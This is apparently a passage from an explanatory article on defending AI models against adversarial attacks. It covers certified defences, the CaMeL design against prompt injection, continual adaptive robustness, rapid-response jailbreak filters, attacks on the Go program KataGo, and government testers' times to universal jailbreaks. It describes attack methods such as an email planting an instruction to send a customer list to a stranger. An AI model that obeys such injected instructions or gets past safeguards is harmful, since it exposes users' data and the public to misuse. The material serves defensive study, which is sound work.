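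The guarantee covers only a small set of changes. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour picture, moves each value by about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale. A slight rotation or a new colour balance usually produces a much larger L2 change. Researchers have proved similar guarantees for some other changes, including rotations, but each needs its own proof, so somebody has to describe the change first. Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each picture to obtain their bounds.

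Language models have a few comparable guarantees. Erase-and-check, one of the defences that Derya and Sunar describe, protects against an attacker who adds text to a harmful request. In its simplest form, it removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and runs a safety filter on every version. If the attacker has added no more tokens than the limit, one version is the original request, so the defence catches the attack as long as the filter recognises that request as harmful.

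This works however strange the added text is. But the system refuses a prompt if the filter flags any version, so false alarms add up. With a limit of 20 tokens and a filter that wrongly flags 1% of texts, the system could refuse as many as 21% of harmless prompts. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the attacker rewords the request instead of adding to it.

### Limiting what injected text can do

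An agent can be safer without recognising planted instructions if those instructions have no way to control its actions. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, built such a system and called it CaMeL. It separates the user's request from any outside text:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. When the program needs information from an email or a web page, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools.
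3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before a tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy. If the policy does not allow the call, it stops or asks the user.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise today's emails and send the summary to a manager, and one email contains an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger. The planning model never reads that email, so it cannot add a step that sends the list. A second model reads the email but cannot send anything. If the email instead causes the second model to return a false address for the manager, the interpreter can detect that the address came from an untrusted email and block the message. These protections do not depend on how the attacker words the instruction.

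CaMeL's guarantee covers the agent's actions and the flow of data, but not the accuracy of the agent's output. A planted sentence could still make a summary wrong or lead the agent to recommend a worse hotel. The guarantee holds only if the interpreter has no errors and somebody has written a suitable policy. CaMeL also does not protect against a user who wants to misuse the model, because the user's own request controls the plan.

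On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, and used nearly three times as many tokens. These drawbacks are moderate compared with those of filters such as PIGuard. The loss in performance is greater for tasks that can't be planned without first reading the outside text, such as a request to do whatever an email asks. Asking the user to approve exceptions also takes time, and users who see many requests may start to approve them without reading them.

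## How well can developers recover once a new attack appears?

Even the best defences let some new attacks through, so it matters how quickly a developer can repair a model already in use. In a 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues turned this idea into a formal standard called continual adaptive robustness.

### Two limits and a grace period

Let K(t) be the set of attacks the developer knows about at time t. It grows whenever somebody publishes a new attack or the developer's own security team finds one. The model's loss at time t is its average loss when the attacker uses the worst known attack on each input:

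L(t) = E[ max over attacks P in K(t) of the loss under P ].

The standard sets two limits on this loss and allows a grace period Δt for repairs:

- L(t) ≤ δ_unknown while any attack in K(t) has been known for less than Δt.
- L(t) ≤ δ_known at all other times, where δ_known is the stricter limit.

Suppose the loss is the model's error rate, the limits are 40% and 70%, and the grace period is seven days.

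1. On day 0 the developer releases an image classifier trained against noise. Its error under noise must be at most 40%.
2. On day 30 a research group publishes an attack that warps images. The error under the worse of noise and warps may now rise to 70%.
3. On day 35 another group publishes a recolouring attack.
4. On day 37 the grace period for warps ends, but the 70% limit still applies because the recolouring attack is only two days old.
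5. From day 42 the error must be at most 40% under the worst of all three attacks.

If a new attack appeared every week, the stricter limit would never apply again. Developers therefore need to finish repairs in less time than usually passes between attacks.

Two simple strategies each fail to meet one part of the standard. Retraining from scratch on every known attack takes too long. Relying on one model built to resist unknown attacks leaves too many errors, because no such model is robust enough yet.

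The standard also has a gap, because its grace period begins only when the developer learns of the attack. Until then the 2024 paper applies the looser limit, so a secret attack could continue for years without breaking any deadline. Dai and colleagues also define a stricter goal, adversarial resilience, in which the grace period begins when the attacker first has the attack. The developer then has to learn from attacked inputs alone, without correct labels or the unaltered originals. An attacker who knows this could send misleading inputs to corrupt what the model learns.

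### Limiting how far an attack moves the outputs

In 2025 Dai and colleagues published the first defence designed for continual adaptive robustness. It rests on a theorem about two attacks with perturbation sets S₁(x) and S₂(x). Let h(x) be the list of scores that the classifier gives to the possible categories, and let

d₁(x) = max over x′ in S₁(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

be the furthest that the first attack can move those scores. Define d₂(x) in the same way for the second attack. The gap between the losses under the two attacks then has an upper limit:

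1. Assume that the loss changes by at most M times any change in the scores. For one picture, the two losses differ by at most M times the distance between the scores of the two attacked versions.
2. That distance is no longer than a detour through the scores of the unaltered picture, which is at most d₁(x) + d₂(x).
3. Averaging over n sample pictures gives

loss under attack 1 − loss under attack 2 ≤ M · average of [ d₁(x) + d₂(x) ] + D.

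D allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, D is about 0.014 for 10,000 pictures at 95% confidence.

Unlike the 2022 theorem behind variation regularisation, this theorem does not require the new perturbation set to contain the old one, so it also covers an attacker who switches from noise to warps.

The theorem suggests penalising the distance that the developer can measure:

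minimise over h: loss under the known attack + λ · average of d(x),

where d(x) is the distance for the known attack and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The developer uses the penalty both in the original training and in each repair. It can shrink only one of the two distances directly, however. If a new attack still moves the scores a long way, the limit on the gap is too loose to be of much help.

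### Learning a new attack without forgetting the old ones

Dai and colleagues tested the penalty on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 categories) and ImageNette, which has ten ImageNet categories. In the main experiment, the developer starts with L2 noise and then learns about warps, L∞ noise and recolouring, one after another. Each repair is a short round of further training. It uses one known attack per batch of pictures and more often picks attacks that the model still fails against. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

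| Stage | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on L2 noise, tested on L2 noise | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Warps appear: accuracy under warps before repair | 2.1 | 48.2 |
| After repair: union accuracy, two attacks | 48.1 | 55.8 |
| L∞ noise appears: accuracy under it before repair | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| After repair: union accuracy, three attacks | 29.0 | 35.7 |
| Recolouring appears: accuracy under it before repair | 62.5 | 72.2 |
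| After repair: union accuracy, four attacks | 29.44 | 34.92 |

The penalty raised the final union accuracy by 5.48 points. Its largest benefit came before the first repair, when the model classified nearly half of the warped pictures correctly despite never having trained on warps. It gave almost no such early benefit against L∞ noise. By the standard of continual adaptive robustness, the model with the penalty could have met limits of about 65% error for known attacks and 85% for new ones. Without the penalty, those figures would have been 71% and 98%. Each repair took only about three hours, but the repaired model still failed on most pictures when the attacker could choose among the four attacks.

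A new repair can also undo earlier ones. If the developer trains only on the newest attack, the model starts to lose its robustness to the others, as Jiang and Singh found with L∞ and L1 noise. Training only on warps cut accuracy under L2 noise from 69.7% to 45.5%, and the next repair, for L∞ noise, cut accuracy under warps from 54.5% to 11.2%. With the penalty, the drops were smaller, from 69.8% to 62.2% and from 61.5% to 47.3%. But even with the penalty, accuracy under warps was down to 25.8% by the end of the sequence, so a developer still has to keep training on the old attacks.

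Developers can also get good results without the penalty. Repairing the model on the worst known attack for each picture, with no penalty, gave a slightly higher final union accuracy of 36.0%, but the last repair took 8.5 hours instead of 3.4. Training from scratch on the union of all four attacks reached 37.4% and took 61 hours. On the other two datasets, training from scratch gave better results than a series of repairs. Whether the penalty is worth using therefore depends on how much a few hours matter.

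Another experiment on ImageNette tested 144 pairs of an initial attack and a new one, drawn from twelve attack types. Using the penalty during the repair usually raised union accuracy, by as much as 8.66 points for a model trained first against warps and then against the Kaleidoscope attack. A version that takes less compute, which measures how far random noise moves the model's scores, helped during the original training but often made results worse during repairs.

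In these experiments, the developer receives the program that produces each new attack and can make as many labelled examples as training needs. This important advantage is realistic when researchers publish their code, but much less so for a company that notices a few strange conversations with its chatbot.

### Repairing a filter from a few examples

Peng and colleagues studied that harder case in *Rapid Response* (2024). They accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and ask how much a developer can learn from the first few. Their method has three steps:

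1. Someone observes one or more examples of a new jailbreak.
2. A language model writes many variants of it, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation.
3. The developer trains an input filter on the variants, together with ordinary prompts so that it does not learn to block everything.

Training the filter on the variants worked best of the five methods compared. With one example of each jailbreak strategy, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new jailbreaks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on a set that differed more from the examples. For an attack that originally succeeded 24% of the time, those reductions would leave success rates of about 0.1% and 1.6%. Attackers who alter a strategy therefore succeed much more often than those who reuse it, though both succeed far less often than before.

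The results also depended on the number and quality of the variants the language model wrote. A model that cannot identify why a jailbreak works may produce variants that share the jailbreak's wording but not its mechanism. The filter could then learn the same kind of shortcut that Li and colleagues found in defences against prompt injection.

Rapid response starts only after somebody has noticed the attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries to automate this step by flagging prompts that look unlike those the filter was trained on, then training the filter on them. The paper reports that the system recognised unfamiliar attacks with 96% accuracy and needed only two rounds of updates to adapt to one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, generates training data for its filters from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. When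 a new kind of misuse appears, the developer can change the list and generate new data.

OpenAI now trains against new attacks on a much larger scale. It used an automated attacker to make its GPT-6 Astra model more resistant to prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, so the share that succeeded fell by a factor of about 18. Because the test used the same family of automated attackers as the training, it measures recovery from known kinds of attack better than resistance to new ones. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also tested the model with attackers that it had kept out of training, and again found an improvement.

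### Patching a superhuman Go program

The board game Go is a cleaner test of whether patches last because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. KataGo, a free Go program, learned by playing against itself, so it faced a strong opponent throughout its training.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned which moves led it into mistakes. The first successful attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. It won more than 99% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, and more than half when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a nearly superhuman level.

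Some Go players objected that this attack exploited a technicality of the scoring, so the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new attacker. The new attacker exploited a more serious weakness. The attacker let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat the attacker.

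People could use the attack too. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never played.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested this patch and two other defences. One repeatedly trained KataGo against new attackers, each trained to beat the latest version. The other replaced its neural network with a vision transformer, whose different design might not have had the same blind spot. Some of the defences stopped the old attacks. The researchers then trained a new attacker against each defended program.

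| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made positions | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and defence | 81% |
| New network design | 78% |

Most of the reliable new attacks still relied on surrounding a ring of stones. The defended programs had learned to handle particular versions of this attack but not the general lesson, which any competent player can grasp once somebody explains it. This is discouraging for rapid response, which also involves training on many variants of a known attack, roughly as the first two defences did.

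The comparison between Go programs and chatbots has limits. The attackers could play as many games as they liked against a program that never changed or banned them, whereas a chatbot company can block suspicious accounts and update its filters every day. A filter can also refuse a doubtful-looking input, but a Go program has to move. But Go is in some ways easier to defend, because the task is narrow and the supply of training games is unlimited, while a general chatbot could have such a weakness in many more places.

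### From minutes to hours

For commercial language models, the best evidence on repairs comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose testers pose as attackers. They record how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak that works nearly as well as having no safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests about biological weapons, testers broke the first in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the second. The first jailbreak got its system to comply with 98% of requests, and the second got 89%.

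Other comparisons in the report show how uneven this progress has been.

| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Recent models from two companies, biological requests | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological ones | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

In data from a public contest, more capable models were hardly more robust, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies, who leads the testers, attributes the improvement to companies' deliberate spending on filters and safety training. If so, developers can speed up their own recovery but cannot expect it to happen by itself as models become more capable.

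The testers kept finding universal jailbreaks in 2026. They needed about six hours to find one for GPT-5.5, and according to the news site The Decoder, it worked on every harmful cybersecurity request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours for the newest ChatGPT. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6, says the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before the July launch, some within hours. The flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in its test of fixed attacks the same month.

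These figures do not show that progress stopped at six or seven hours. The seven-hour attack targeted biology, which companies had defended most heavily, while the six-hour attack targeted cybersecurity. An earlier model was jailbroken in 10 minutes on requests outside biology, so six hours may be a considerable improvement. But the models, the requests and probably the testers' methods differed. Davies calls the time to a jailbreak a rough measure, and each figure comes from a single search, which luck could have shortened or lengthened.

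The figures also don't show how long a criminal would need to find a jailbreak. In its work with the institute in 2025, OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could attack the rest separately. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. However, many attackers can search at the same time, and once one of them finds a jailbreak, anyone who receives a copy can use it in minutes.

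### Layers of protection

A company gains time for repairs if a jailbreak defeats only one of several safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes five kinds:

- Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.
- Classifiers watch the model's internal activations and can stop an answer while the model is writing it.
- A separate scan checks certain conversations and blocks unsafe output.
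- Automated systems look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and OpenAI can act against the accounts involved.
- Only approved defenders get access to the most sensitive abilities.

If three layers each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% would get past all three. Real layers are rarely independent. Mohanty and colleagues found that one change of formatting defeated their whole defence, and the institute's universal jailbreaks also got past complete systems. Layers help most when they use different evidence. A disguised request may fool both the model and a filter that reads the same text, but the disguise does not hide that one account has sent hundreds of rejected requests.

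In February 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* presented an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against some of the strongest filters in use. The institute advises companies to monitor patterns across their traffic instead of relying only on checks of individual exchanges.

In a recent case, a second layer of safeguards made up for a weakness in the model itself. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that an early version, with its outer biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. SecureBio reported its first findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, 11 days before the public release. An updated version refused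 every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused them all along, so the weakness would probably not have exposed the public to this particular misuse. OpenAI already knew which behaviour SecureBio was testing, so the perfect score after the repair is weaker evidence than it looks.

Forgetting seems to be a practical problem for these models too. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra, released in September, against jailbreaks found in earlier testing to make sure old weaknesses had not returned. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as observing "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in the two models it released in November. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse. The quoted statement gives no cause, so the loss may be unrelated to earlier repairs.

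OpenAI says that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It concedes that they also get in the way of legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Starting with broad restrictions is a reasonable way to handle unknown attacks if the company later relaxes them.

### The time before a fix

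Users and the public are exposed from the time an attacker has a working method until the repair reaches every copy of the model. This period consists of the time before the developer learns of the attack, the time to build a repair, and the time to install it. Faster training shortens only the time to build the repair.

Developers can shorten the first part by searching for attacks themselves. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It continues the search after release, and says that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a countermeasure and tests again. The search did not remove the underlying weakness before the launch. Penligent reports that OpenAI had dealt with the specific attacks the institute reported, but that the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

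Bug bounties pay people outside the company to report weaknesses. They can also give some idea of how hard a system is to break. The AI Security Institute notes that only one attack fully succeeded in more than 3,700 hours of attempts by people to break Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Bounties attract people who would rather have the reward than use or sell the jailbreak, which may exclude the most dangerous attackers. They also work only if the company accepts and answers reports, which was not Adversa AI's experience with Google and xAI.

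When a serious jailbreak becomes known before a repair is ready, the surest way to end the exposure is to withdraw the model. Something similar happened to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers broke its safeguards. CybersecAsia reports that the US Commerce Department imposed export controls, which led to a temporary worldwide shutdown, and that Anthropic brought the model back with a new filter. The company says the filter blocks that exploit in more than 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts still worked and each was independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so developers also need to limit repeated attempts. The 99% figure also doesn't measure protection against variants of the exploit, the kind of attack that defeated the patched versions of KataGo.

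A shutdown protects everyone at once but takes the model away from all its legitimate users, and few companies would choose one for a minor weakness. The developer of an open-weight model can't shut it down, because old copies stay in use. Anyone running a copy can also remove its outer filters, so the weakness can be exploited indefinitely. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable closed models are still useful, because they delay the day when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use the delay to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers have equally capable tools for finding them.
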